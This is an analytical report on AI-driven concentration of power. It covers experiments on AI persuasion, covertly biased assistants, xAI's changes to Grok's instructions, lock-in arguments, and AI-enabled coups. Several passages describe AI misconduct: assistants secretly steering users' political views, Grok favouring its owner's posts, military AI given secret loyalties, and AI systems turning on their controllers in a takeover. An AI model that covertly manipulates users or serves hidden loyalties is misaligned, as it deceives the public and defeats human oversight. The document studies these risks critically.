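Frontier AI companies may have an advantage in persuasion, but it would come more from how they train their models than from the models' size. Ten times as much computing power made a model only about 1.6 points more persuasive. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, apparently because OpenAI had changed the later stages of its training. The researchers who measured these effects warn that powerful actors with privileged access to such training methods could gain a substantial advantage in shaping public opinion. Others could still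 build a fairly persuasive chatbot without a frontier company's permission. Picking the most persuasive of several replies raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, which matched the August 2024 version of GPT-4o but not the later one.

AI chatbots may shift people's views of candidates less than their views of policies. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes an experiment by Lin and colleagues in which more than 2,300 Americans chatted with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 election. Support for the model's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, and about a third of that increase remained a month later. A similar experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs found an effect of more than 10 points. Political advertising typically shifts vote choices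 by less than one percentage point. But the participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), and voters who knew that might avoid the conversation.

AI now persuades people better than experts do, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI against experts including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues and had an average of eight paid hours to prepare. AI moved opinion by about 13 points and the debaters by about 8. Its advantage seems to come from writing faster and at greater length, because it disappeared when the AI had to write as slowly and briefly as a person. AI also raised more for charity than professional fundraisers did, increasing the average donation out of a £1 bonus by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for the fundraisers.

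When the researchers surveyed 2,782 of the participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The debaters and other human persuaders no longer had a detectable effect. A campaign that relied on AI would therefore have to hold the conversations close to election day or keep repeating them, as campaigns already do with advertising.

### Assistants that lean

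An owner who wanted to influence users secretly would not tell them that the assistant was trying to persuade them. In *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), about 300 Democrats and Republicans discussed unfamiliar political topics, or how to divide a city's budget, with a liberal, conservative or neutral assistant. They didn't know about the bias. The opinions and decisions of those given a biased assistant moved towards its side, even when that side opposed their own party. As in the other experiments, though, the researchers required everyone to discuss politics.

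In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a biased assistant in ordinary use. They built an assistant that 3,160 registered voters from three American states used for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, a randomly chosen group used a version that argued against their existing view of universal basic income, but only when the subject could come up naturally. The rest kept the normal assistant, and at the end some of them had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued with them about basic income.

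Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions about a tenth as much as a single open argument did (0.034 versus 0.36 standard deviations). In a hypothetical vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, the open argument would have changed the result by 21 percentage points and the hidden campaign by one point, too little to distinguish from zero.

The assistant had few chances to persuade anyone. It mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations and never mentioned it to four in ten users, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. When it raised the subject, it typically spent 54 words on it, compared with 212 in the open argument. Users in the top third for openings in earlier conversations had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those in the bottom third, but their opinions moved no further. Users also became slightly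 more likely to call the assistant biased and slightly less willing to keep using it.

Velez and colleagues changed only the assistant's instructions. A determined company could also train the lean into the model or have the assistant draw on sources that support its view, and could continue for years. In a side test, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with an assistant that presented it favourably. Opinions moved by 0.17 standard deviations, of which 0.10 remained three weeks later. A lean is therefore likely to matter most when users raise the subject themselves. But Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few people have firm views on it, and they expect smaller effects on a polarised issue or in a major election.

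### Changes to Grok's answers

The best-known cases of someone changing a chatbot's political answers involve Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In February 2025, users discovered a hidden instruction for Grok to ignore sources saying that Musk or Trump spread misinformation. An xAI executive said an employee had added the instruction without approval, and the company removed it. That May, Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into answers about baseball and sinus treatments. xAI blamed another unauthorised change and began publishing Grok's instructions. Musk, who grew up in South Africa, had made similar claims, but no public evidence shows that he ordered the change.

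Musk's role was more open that summer. In June, he objected publicly when Grok wrote that right-wing political violence had been more common than left-wing violence since 2016, and said he was working on it. In July, Grok praised Hitler in posts on X after xAI had told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. xAI apologised. The *New York Times* asked successive versions of Grok the same 41 political questions and found that by July 11 its answers to more than half had moved to the right.

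Users also noticed that month that a new version, Grok 4, sometimes searched for Musk's own posts before answering questions on subjects such as the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. xAI said the model had inferred that it should align itself with the company, and changed its instructions to stop the searches. If that account is right, an assistant can come to favour its owner's views without anyone ordering it to.

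Users quickly caught the crude changes made to Grok in February and May, so these cases provide little evidence about how often subtler changes go unnoticed. It is also unknown whether any of the changes shifted what Grok's users believed.

### Who asks AI about politics?

Most Americans still learn about candidates from sources other than chatbots. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* reports that in May 2026, 15% of survey respondents thought they were likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates, compared with 68% for news articles. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports a later poll in which 21% of adults said they had used AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue, or planned to. The two surveys asked different questions, so they don't show how fast use is growing. In Verasight's March survey, *Views on AI in elections*, 63% said they would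 be uncomfortable letting a chatbot help them choose a candidate.

Politics also makes up a small share of what people discuss with AI. In *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, Zu (2026) found political content, defined broadly to include dealings with government offices, in 3.9% of 4.3 million publicly available conversations. Most users in those political conversations wanted information or help with a document. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* reports that politics made up about half a percent of American conversations with Anthropic's assistant in April and May 2026, and that only 3% of those political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation. In late September, shortly before the midterms, users asked for a voting recommendation in about one conversation in 10,000.

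These small shares are compatible with a fifth of adults consulting AI before an election. If someone has 200 conversations a year with an assistant and asks about the ballot in one of them, only half a percent of their conversations are about elections, yet they may follow the answer. They may also struggle to check it. In AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), only 20% of Americans said it was easy to verify whether information from AI was accurate. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, how often a persuader made inaccurate claims was almost unrelated to whether people felt lied to.

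It isn't clear how easily the people who ask an assistant about elections could be swayed. Velez and colleagues expect them to be unusually interested in politics and therefore hard to persuade. That is plausible for a presidential race, but people may also ask about a county judge or a ballot measure they know nothing about, and the assistant's answer may be the only one they read.

### From the laboratory to an election

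An experiment in which AI moves opinion by 10 points does not imply that AI could move an election by 10 points. A person who goes from 20 to 30 on a scale of agreement still disagrees and would probably vote the same way. But some people do change sides. In the 2026 experiments, 48% of those who began by opposing the assigned view supported it after talking to AI. The larger problem with extrapolating to elections is that everyone in the treatment groups talked to AI, whereas most voters would not.

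Suppose a country has 10 million voters, and one company's assistant recommends the same candidate to everyone who asks. If 5% of voters ask and a tenth of those switch to that candidate, the candidate gains 50,000 votes, or half a percentage point. That is roughly the gain Fox News produced in the towns that received it. If two-thirds of those who switched switch back before election day, the gain falls to about 17,000 votes, which is enough to decide a very close election but far from enough to guarantee a win.

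There may also be a limit to how much a ten-minute conversation can persuade people, since the 2025 experiments found only small gains from larger models. But a company could still reach more people. If the share of voters who asked the assistant in the example rose from 5% to 50%, the candidate would gain 5 points before any of the effect faded. The rarity of political conversations therefore offers less protection than it seems to, because people's habits could change within a few years.

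### Rival assistants and outside tests

With several assistants on the market, one company's political lean could offset another's. This works for a contest between two parties if the owners support different sides, but less well on questions where the owners want the same thing. Anthropic and OpenAI's president have funded opposing political networks, but every AI company would have to pay a tax on AI profits. The government must also allow competing assistants. China regulates what chatbots may say about politics, and the main American assistants aren't officially available there. DeepSeek's app avoids questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings, and a Chinese user can't easily switch to an assistant that answers them.

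Hackenburg and colleagues also warn that if both sides in an election rely on the same few AI models, the companies that supply those models gain influence by deciding which positions the models will argue for. Giving both campaigns equal access wouldn't remove that influence. Freely available models could, but only if they were about as persuasive as the companies' best.

Outsiders can also test an assistant for bias by asking it the same political questions and comparing the answers. *Beyond Western Politics* (2025) cites earlier research that found ChatGPT to the left of the average American. A lean alone doesn't show that the owner wanted it, since it may come from the text a model learned from or from the people who rated its answers during training. A sudden change is better evidence of the owner's intent, as it was when Sinclair bought television stations. Such tests work best when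 an assistant gives everyone the same answers, because a tester with a new account could miss a lean shown only to long-standing users in a few swing states.

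## Could power gained through capture become permanent?

A company whose chatbot helped it win one election would still have to win the next, and a scandal, a rival or a recession could defeat it. Power that faces such risks every year may last for decades, but it can't last indefinitely unless the risks almost vanish. A regime with a 2.3% chance of falling each year has even odds of surviving 30 years. To have even odds of surviving a million years, its yearly chance of falling would have to be about one in 1.4 million. AI could therefore make captured power last for decades by making rulers somewhat safer, but to make it permanent, AI would have to protect them from nearly everything that could ever remove them.

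Some researchers think power gained through capture could become permanent because advanced AI could remove what has ended past regimes. Workers and soldiers might no longer be able to bring down a ruler by refusing to cooperate, AI systems could keep pursuing a ruler's aims after the ruler's death, and a dominant power might have no foreign rivals.

### Why totalitarian states fell

*The totalitarian threat*, by the economist Bryan Caplan (2008), asks whether a totalitarian state, one that tries to control almost every part of life, could last. In excerpts he posted on Econlib in 2005, Caplan noted that the main examples were short-lived. Hitler's regime lasted less than 13 years. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives after Mao's death. Caplan argued that if something about totalitarianism makes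 it short-lived, it probably isn't a global catastrophic risk. But if these regimes were merely unlucky, a later one could learn from their mistakes.

Caplan thought the hardest problem for such regimes was succession. The founders need heirs who believe in the system as firmly as they did. As long as freer countries exist, a regime has to let its future leaders learn from those countries or fall dangerously behind, but what the leaders learn may destroy their faith in the system. Mikhail Gorbachev, who rose through the Communist Party and then loosened its control, fits this account well. Caplan concluded that the main things to fear are political movement towards a world government and technologies that help rulers with succession.

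The Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948 without solving Caplan's dilemma. It has twice passed power from father to son, even though its rival next door, South Korea, is much richer and freer. The Chinese Communist Party has governed since 1949, although it abandoned much of Mao's programme. A ruling group can therefore stay in power after its original aims change, and the people it excludes from government can remain excluded.

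### Without workers or soldiers

Rulers have often fallen when the people who enforced their orders stopped doing so. In December 1989 Romania's army changed sides during mass protests, and Nicolae Ceaușescu fled the same day. Suppose a ruler needs 100,000 police and soldiers to hold a capital city. If machines did the policing and 500 technicians maintained them, the ruler would have to keep only those 500 loyal, and could afford to make them rich. Mass refusal would no longer threaten the ruler, but a small conspiracy still could, because each technician would have far more leverage than a police officer has now.

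To remove that danger too, AI would have to do nearly all the work the ruling group relied on, including repairing power stations and making chips. The AI systems would also have to obey the group rather than ministers, courts or military officers. Lobbying alone doesn't give a group that control. A company can own most of a country's media and have many allies in its parliament without commanding any of its armed forces.

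AI's effect also depends on how well the threat of revolt restrained rulers before. The economist Ludwig von Mises argued that dictators must follow public opinion or face overthrow, so a dictatorship and a democracy with the same public opinion would have the same policies. In *Mises' democracy–dictatorship equivalence theorem*, Caplan (2008) replies that Mises seriously overestimated the power of revolution. If Caplan is right, AI would remove a check that was already weak in most dictatorships. Democracies would lose more, because their citizens can back up their votes with strikes and protests.

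### Aims that outlive the rulers

Holden Karnofsky, an early proponent of the idea that AI could make societies stable for billions of years, admitted in *Weak point in “most important century”* (Cold Takes) that his treatment of it was "pretty hand-wavy" and had no in-depth technical report behind it. *AGI and lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) tried to supply the missing argument. It claims that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any mental work people can, would make it technically feasible to preserve detailed goals perfectly and to build institutions that would competently pursue them for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. It does not predict that anyone will do this.

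The philosopher William MacAskill made a similar case in his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future* and explained how it might work in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). A ruling group would write a constitution and train an AI whose goal is to enforce it. The group would then give the AI authority over every military and police system, store copies in many places, and regularly reload the original to check that the working versions hadn't changed.

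Copying is the strongest part of this design. Suppose there are five copies, each with a 1% chance of becoming corrupted in a given year, and an annual check restores any copy that disagrees with the majority. Corruption survives the check only if at least three copies are corrupted in the same year, a chance of about one in 100,000. With 11 copies, the chance is about one in two billion. No human institution is that reliable. But the calculation assumes that the copies become corrupted independently. A flaw in the original would be in every copy, and so would any change made by someone with authority to update them.

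A ruler who keeps the power to change the AI's goals also leaves that power to whoever inherits or steals the password. Giving up the power protects the goals, but then nobody can correct a mistake, including one that harms the ruler. MacAskill compares reloading the original AI to consulting the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton about the US Constitution. In 1791, a few years after they had helped to write and promote the Constitution, the two men disagreed about whether it allowed a national bank. An AI would at least answer consistently, so the system could still be stable, though it might not do what its founders would have wanted.

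MacAskill also suggests ways to avoid the problem of succession without a written constitution. Rulers might live indefinitely, through medicine or as digital copies of themselves. He imagines Stalin in the 1950s training an AI to imitate his personality closely, then staffing the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of it. A later regime might even design its citizens to approve of it, so that it wouldn't need to watch them. These ideas depend on technologies that don't exist, and they matter only for rule that lasts longer than a human life, since a 50-year-old ruler can usually expect to live another 30 years anyway.

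The economist Robin Hanson doubts that immortality would keep anyone's values fixed. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (Overcoming Bias), he observes that firms, cities and nations can last more or less forever, yet their values often change greatly. Software doesn't die either, but it needs constant changes and tends to decay. MacAskill could answer that the values of human organisations change largely because new people keep joining, which wouldn't happen with copies of one AI. Hanson's objection is still reasonable, since it isn't clear that an AI will keep its values separate from everything else it learns, and nobody has run such a system for even a decade.

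The law lets a company outlive its founders, which partly solves the problem of succession. Its owners' control may not last as long. Anthropic's founders, for instance, lose their majority of the votes if too few of them stay in the holding company. Heirs, investors and new managers may also have different goals from the founders. If the company needs these people, it faces a milder version of the problem Caplan's dictators face.

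### A world without rivals

Rose Hadshar, a Forethought researcher who wrote the 80,000 Hours profile on power concentration, told podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi in December 2025 that earlier regimes fell partly because of rival powers. Other countries conquered Nazi Germany and visibly outcompeted the Soviet Union. If a single power dominated the world, neither could happen.

Making captured power permanent would be very hard. According to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a regime would first have to dominate much of the world and then eliminate foreign competition, internal resistance, and political and social change. A company that completely captured the US government would still face China, which has its own AI developers and nuclear weapons. A country might try to dominate by outgrowing the rest of the world economically, but 80,000 Hours thinks it would have to give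 up some of the benefits of trade, keep its technology from spreading, and start with more than half of world output. No country today produces much more than a quarter.

In *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, the philosopher Eric Schliesser (2022) finds the same weakness in the lock-in argument. The institution that Finnveden and colleagues describe would last for millions of years if a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and gave it the means to defend itself. Schliesser calls it utopian to expect the great powers to make peace while climate change puts them under growing stress. He also thinks MacAskill treats technology as the cause of fixed values and neglects the political institutions that keep values diverse. MacAskill's example of an age when ideas were still open is China's Hundred Schools of Thought, which flourished during the Warring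 States period, when no empire could impose one set of ideas.

MacAskill responds to the problem of rivals by arguing that if AI research speeds itself up, a small lead could quickly become decisive, and the leader wouldn't need the other powers to agree to anything. For this to happen, the leader would have to pull away from its competitors, and the speed-ups that several AI companies reported in 2026 don't yet show one of them doing so. The other powers would also have to stand by while it happened. A nuclear-armed state that expected to lose its independence within two years would have good reason to threaten war, sabotage data centres or steal the leader's models.

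Rivals might also survive without being able to threaten one another, in which case a captured state could keep its share of the world without ruling all of it. MacAskill suggests that countries could sign treaties and build them into their military AI systems, so that no country could break them. Advanced technology might also make territory much easier to defend than to attack, especially if countries or companies settled other star systems. Defence has had the advantage before, with castles and then with trenches, but attackers eventually overcame both.

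A reader of Forethought's *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better* objected that anyone who fixes their goals forever will lose to those who can still adapt. That seems right for as long as the two compete. A regime can stop adapting without losing only once it has no rivals or is safe from them, so most of the argument for permanence depends on a regime reaching that position. A rigid regime can last for decades without reaching it, as North Korea has shown.

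### How ten years could become a million

A regime could secure the distant future in stages. MacAskill describes a "lock-in escape velocity", at which leaders who are secure for 10 years use that time to secure the next 20, then use those 20 to secure the next 40, and so on.

Whether leaders could keep captured power permanently depends on how quickly their risk of losing it falls. Suppose they have a 10% chance of losing power in each stage, and each stage lasts twice as long as the one before, starting at about ten years. They have about a 35% chance of getting through ten stages, or roughly 10,000 years, and a 17% chance of lasting more than a million years. Their chance of lasting forever is zero, because they face the same 10% risk in an endless series of stages. If the risk instead halves at every stage, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, they have about an 81% chance of never losing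 power. To keep the risk falling like this, they would have to keep finding ways to make themselves safer faster than new dangers appeared.

MacAskill gives a reason to think that leaders who captured power might face fewer new threats over time. Inventions have often upset established rulers, and a society that had discovered almost everything would have few left to make. But the leaders would first have to survive the earlier inventions, which would probably come in quick succession, and some would help their opponents. The leaders are therefore likely to be most vulnerable in the early stages, when ordinary politics could also still stop them.

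### From rival owners to a single ruler

Lock-in in the strict sense requires a group that can keep acting together. A captured democracy lacks such a group because those who have captured it have conflicting interests and compete for influence over officials. Such a system can still last a long time, as planter rule in the American South did.

Hadshar describes a form of capture that AI could make more durable. In this scenario, Americans still vote, but political parties pick their candidates with the help of AI systems that lean towards the big technology companies. Hardly anyone has a job, so the candidate who offers the best payments wins, while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment behind the scenes. People go along with it because they are getting richer. This might continue for decades, but Hadshar also expects that AI tools could help a majority organise much faster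 than it can today.

From there, one person could take sole power through the armed forces. 80,000 Hours lists three ways to gain control of military AI: a government might train the systems to obey a particular leader rather than the law, developers might give them a secret loyalty, or someone might hack them. A small force may be enough if nobody else steps in. Sixty soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and ten carried out a coup in Ghana in 1981. But coups almost never happen in mature democracies, where many more people would have to stand aside.

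Capture could make a seizure of power easier without causing it. A supplier would want to influence the officials who decide how to buy and test military AI, and a captured legislature might not ask who can give the machines orders. In a fictional scenario from 80,000 Hours, the US government merges the country's AI projects under a council with nine seats. One company holds only three seats, but its AI systems draft the council's proposals and assess its options. By 2035 its executives could seize control but no longer need to. The scenario is coherent, but it depends on the government merging rival projects and then failing to check the systems that advise it.

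The other owners have strong reasons to resist. If five owners each hold a fifth of the influence in a country and one tries to take all of it, the other four stand to lose their shares. They have money, AI systems and allies in government, so they are much better able to fight back than the public is. Anthropic and OpenAI's president funded opposing political networks in 2026, so they would be unlikely to form a dictatorship together. Yet rivalry can also make a seizure of power more likely, because an owner who expects another to try may decide to go first.

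The five could also agree to share power permanently. Oligarchs have usually struggled to keep such bargains because any of them can cheat once they grow stronger. An AI that enforced the bargain would remove that problem, provided that every owner could verify that it didn't secretly favour one of them. Nobody can yet read an AI system's goals reliably enough to verify this. If that becomes possible, a group of quarrelling owners could become almost as stable as a single ruler, and the rest of the population would lose its best chance of finding an ally among them.

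### AI that stops obeying

All these routes assume that AI systems reliably do what a small group wants, even when its orders are illegal or conflict with one another. Such obedience is harder to maintain the longer it has to last. A system that obeys for 20 years under engineers' supervision would be enough for an ordinary dictator, but lock-in would require it to keep obeying after its makers had died, while it learned new things and helped design its own replacements.

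80,000 Hours points out that people who want power may not trust AI systems with it if those systems could turn on them, which could protect everyone else. But a reckless or desperate leader might take the risk. If the systems did turn on that leader, the result would be an AI takeover, and the public wouldn't necessarily regain any power.

### How bad would it be?

80,000 Hours gives a fair amount of weight to the intuition that it's wrong to hand the future to a few people, and calls its more specific arguments "brittle". Tyranny is the most obvious danger. MacAskill thinks that people who seek and win supreme power are more likely to be sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic. That may be less true of someone who gained power by running a successful company than of someone who fought a civil war. But nothing would force even a decent ruler to consider other people's interests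 when doing so was inconvenient.

Others think life under permanent rulers might be tolerable, partly because of the wealth that AI could create. 80,000 Hours also notes that autocrats often censor and torture people because they fear losing power, so a ruler who could never lose it would have less reason to. This is plausible, but it doesn't apply while rulers are still consolidating power, when they would be least secure, or to rulers who are cruel out of spite or ideology. Rulers would also have no need for repression if they had designed the population to agree with them, but few people would consider that an improvement.

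The people who end up in power might also mean well, and may have taken control reluctantly to stop a dangerous race between AI companies. Suppose that one ruler in ten is a monster. A country with ten successive rulers, each in power for 30 years, has about a 65% chance of getting at least one monster. A country with one permanent ruler has only a 10% chance, but if its ruler is a monster, it will never be rid of them. On average, both countries spend a tenth of their time under monsters, but the country with ten rulers can learn from a bad one and choose the next more carefully.

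The same reasoning applies to moral mistakes by people who aren't monsters. Victorian and Roman leaders confidently held many views that now seem appalling, and 80,000 Hours asks what would have happened if those views had become permanent policy. MacAskill suspects that moral progress, like scientific progress, comes partly from older generations dying and younger ones seeing things differently. Rulers who never died, or who chose their successors' values, would stop that process. They would also hear fewer objections, because nobody could force them to listen. In *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, recorded in February 2026, he argues against locking in even today's best guesses about a good future, because they probably contain errors that nobody can see yet.

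MacAskill's 2022 book proposed a "long reflection", in which humanity would make itself safe and then spend as long as it needed, perhaps centuries, working out what to value before doing anything irreversible. He acknowledged the paradox that some institutions would have to be locked in to keep everything else open. Hanson thinks MacAskill underestimates the danger, because an authority strong enough to hold back every country and company that wanted to move sooner would also be strong enough to impose its own values. Schliesser adds that most of MacAskill's own examples of long-lasting values came from conquest, so they offer little support for the hope that lock-in could be benevolent.

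## Is capture a distinct catastrophic risk, and how likely is it?

Permanent rule by a few people could also begin with a coup, and people could lose their influence to AI systems rather than to other people. If capture is only an early stage of those dangers, preventing them would deal with capture too, but it needs its own safeguards if it can do lasting harm by itself.

### Capture and its neighbours

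| | Who gains power | Does the AI obey its owners? | Are laws broken? | How visible is it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capture by companies | Owners and their political allies | Yes | Not necessarily | Low, because it happens piece by piece |
| AI-enabled coup | A leader or small group | It obeys the plotters | Usually | Hidden at first, then obvious |
| AI takeover | AI systems | No | Almost certainly | Possibly hidden until late |
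| Gradual disempowerment | Nobody in particular, or AI systems | Mostly, task by task | Seldom | Low, because it takes years |
| Ordinary inequality | The rich | Yes | No | High, because statistics track it |

Inequality can rise sharply without capture. If AI doubled the incomes of the poorest people in a country and made a few owners a hundred times richer, but voters could still raise the owners' taxes the next year, nobody would have captured the state. Capture can also happen in a country with no poverty. If everyone received $100,000 a year from AI profits, but the six people who owned the AI decided the budget and who could run for office, the public would have lost control of its government.

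Only the second country could meet Stead and Hobbs's definition of extreme power concentration, because voters in the first can still reverse the outcome. The first country's inequality is still harmful, and Stead and Hobbs point out that severe inequality already causes deaths.

Capture and gradual disempowerment are harder to tell apart. A ministry may come to run entirely on one company's AI without anyone seeking power. This becomes capture once the company starts using that dependence to steer the ministry's decisions, and outsiders might not notice the change for years.

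### Coups

In the 2025 Forethought report *AI-enabled coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider AI that surpasses the best human experts at skills needed to seize power, such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber attacks. They expect the most likely plotters to be leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials, and warn that such plotters could succeed even in an established democracy. Besides secret loyalties, they worry about an AI workforce loyal only to the person in charge and a few people having exclusive access to the capabilities a coup requires.

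Davidson discussed three routes to seizing power with AI in an interview with Wiblin (2025), *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group…*. Plotters could subvert an existing army, or a private group could build its own AI-controlled force. An elected leader could also use AI to dismantle checks and balances, which Davidson calls "autocratisation" and which is very close to capture. Viktor Orbán did something similar in Hungary without AI, mostly through lawful votes in parliament.

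The main practical difference between capture and a coup is that a coup usually forces people to take sides. Officers have to decide whether to obey an illegal order, and judges and foreign governments have to decide whether to recognise the new rulers. Capture is harder to notice, because a company that gets 100 favourable laws through a legislature over ten years never gives anyone an order they could refuse. But it is also easier to reverse, at least in its early years, because opponents have several elections in which to stop it, whereas a coup may be over in a day.

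### A separate risk or a risk factor?

The best reason to treat capture as a distinct risk is that it could happen even if AI were perfectly safe in other respects. Suppose developers learned to make AI do exactly what its owners want, and trained every system to refuse illegal orders. An AI takeover and most coups would become very unlikely. But a company could still use its AI to draft bills, choose which legislators to support and argue with voters, because all of that is legal. If the company gained enough influence over the legislature, it could also change which orders were illegal.

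In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) treat corporate power mainly as a risk factor, something that may not destroy humanity's future by itself but makes such a catastrophe more likely or harder to deal with. The usual example is a war between great powers, which could lead one of them to use biological weapons. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that companies with more lobbying power could similarly obstruct the political decisions needed to deal with other threats. They cite Australia's attempt in 2021 to make platforms pay for news. Facebook restricted news outlets on its site and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine before the parties reached an agreement.

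A made-up example shows how a risk factor adds to the total. In it, AI companies have a 20% chance of capturing the governments that regulate them. The chance of an AI-assisted pandemic is 3% if they do and 1% if they don't. Capture then adds 0.4 percentage points to the risk of a pandemic (20% of the two-point difference). If those 0.4 points are already included under "pandemics", listing them again under "capture" would count them twice. A separate entry for capture should include only the harm it would do without a pandemic or some other disaster. Permanently excluding most people from government would be one such harm.

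Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen do allow for that kind of harm. They consider a stable repressive regime an existential catastrophe in itself, because it would destroy humanity's long-term potential. They discuss state surveillance rather than corporate control, although they note that private companies supply much of the technology. They deliberately leave out AI that could match people at most work, so their paper doesn't test the stronger arguments for lock-in.

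A catastrophe of this kind needn't begin with a disaster. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes room for this by splitting the probability of a permanent existential outcome, *E*, into two parts:

P(*E*) = P(*E* with *C*) + P(*E* without *C*)

Here *C* is a civilisation-scale catastrophe, such as a collapse of essential infrastructure. Capture that led to permanent disempowerment but left everyone alive and prosperous would belong in the second part. An estimate that covers only mass-casualty disasters treats that part as zero.

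The paper also argues that evidence for one step towards catastrophe isn't evidence for the next. By that standard, the case for capture as a catastrophe in its own right is incomplete. Peru, South Africa and Hungary show that a few people can capture politicians, courts or news outlets, but all three captures ended. Developments such as automated armies and AI that keeps serving a ruler's aims might make a future capture permanent, but they would help someone who took power in a coup just as much. Capture starts differently from the other dangers, but it would probably need the same technology to last.

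### Harms that make each other worse

*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) describes how harms from AI such as disinformation, cyberattacks, unemployment and concentrated wealth could combine into a polycrisis, a set of crises that together do more damage than they would separately. Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that each harm could weaken society's ability to deal with the rest. Unemployment and inequality could turn people against the state. Repeated attacks could exhaust public institutions, much as Covid at its peaks left British hospitals with little spare capacity. Disinformation could keep people from agreeing on what had gone wrong.

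The rich might also be slow to act because they could buy protection from many of these harms. An AI failure that shuts a public hospital matters less to someone who can pay for a private one. This would make capture more dangerous, since the people with the most influence over a captured government would have less reason than others to want the problem fixed.

In Bales's account, concentrated power is both a cause and a result. A moderate concentration of wealth and power is one of the initial harms, and an extreme concentration is one of three ways the crisis could end in catastrophe. The other two are that AI systems come to make most of society's important decisions, or that they deliberately seize power. Extreme concentration would make it easier for AI systems to seize power, because those working for a few powerful people might already control a great deal and could take the rest in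 a single strike. Bales mentions a similar explanation for why the Spanish conquered parts of South America, where power was concentrated, more easily than North America, where it was dispersed.

Bales claims only that a catastrophic polycrisis is plausible enough to investigate, and mostly sets aside AI's benefits and the ways one harm might reduce another. For example, a dramatic accident could lead to careful regulation. The data-centre votes of 2026 suggest that this kind of correction can happen, at least where people can see the harm and vote on it directly.

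The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive risks, in which one overwhelming event such as a takeover by superintelligent AI causes the catastrophe, from accumulative risks, in which smaller harms weaken society until it collapses under a shock it could once have survived. Capture fits the accumulative pattern better, because each weakened rule or appointment of a friendly official may look tolerable on its own. But this argument is hard to test, since almost any harm could be described as another step towards collapse. It would be more convincing if its supporters specified in advance which changes would show that society was losing its ability to recover.

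### What AI companies say

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has warned about concentrated power more openly than most people in his position. In his January 2026 essay "The Adolescence of Technology", he wrote that "humanity is about to be handed almost unimaginable power" (quoted in Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*). Semafor lists the essay's main dangers as AI seizing power, autocratic states using AI for repression, and individuals making biological weapons. Amodei also named AI companies as a possible threat.

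A month later, Amodei told a podcast that he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with the concentration of power in the industry, which had come about "almost overnight, almost by accident", Fortune (2026) reported. The remark is somewhat credible because it doesn't flatter his company. But an executive risks little by expressing discomfort, and Anthropic's founders later kept a majority of the votes on most matters when they sold shares to the public. Amodei was also talking about how much power the companies have, which is weaker evidence that they will capture governments.

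*Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) examined 539 public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies and found that almost none acknowledged the concentration of power as a risk of AI. The sample didn't include OpenAI or Anthropic, which were not publicly traded when the researchers chose it. The finding is weak evidence about the size of the risk, because companies write annual reports mainly to tell investors what could hurt the company, and investors may see a gain in the company's power as good news.

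### The 18% estimate

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), from the same research group, reports a figure that could easily be mistaken for the probability of capture. The group surveyed 272 AI experts in three rounds between September and November 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic.

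On average, they put the probability of catastrophic harm from "power centralization" by 2030 at 18.0% (95% confidence interval 12.1% to 24.8%), assuming that governments and companies took no further measures against AI risks. The average fell to 11% if governments and companies took practical, cost-effective measures.

The 18% covers catastrophic harm from any AI-driven concentration of power and resources that led to an unfair distribution of benefits and more inequality. It isn't the probability that companies will capture a state, let alone that their power will become permanent. The scale also set very different thresholds for different harms. A financial loss of $100 billion counted as catastrophic, as did more than a million deaths or "global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in". The breakdown of democratic institutions and an authoritarian takeover counted only as "severe",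 one level lower. One expert could therefore answer 18% because of possible financial losses while thinking lock-in almost impossible, and another could answer 18% because of lock-in alone.

Some experts clearly had economics in mind. One pointed out that the ten largest companies in the S&P 500, most of them now AI companies, made up 38% of the index. Another expected the dominant firms to drive start-ups out of business. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds may not be equivalent, and that lock-in might belong with harms far worse than a million deaths.

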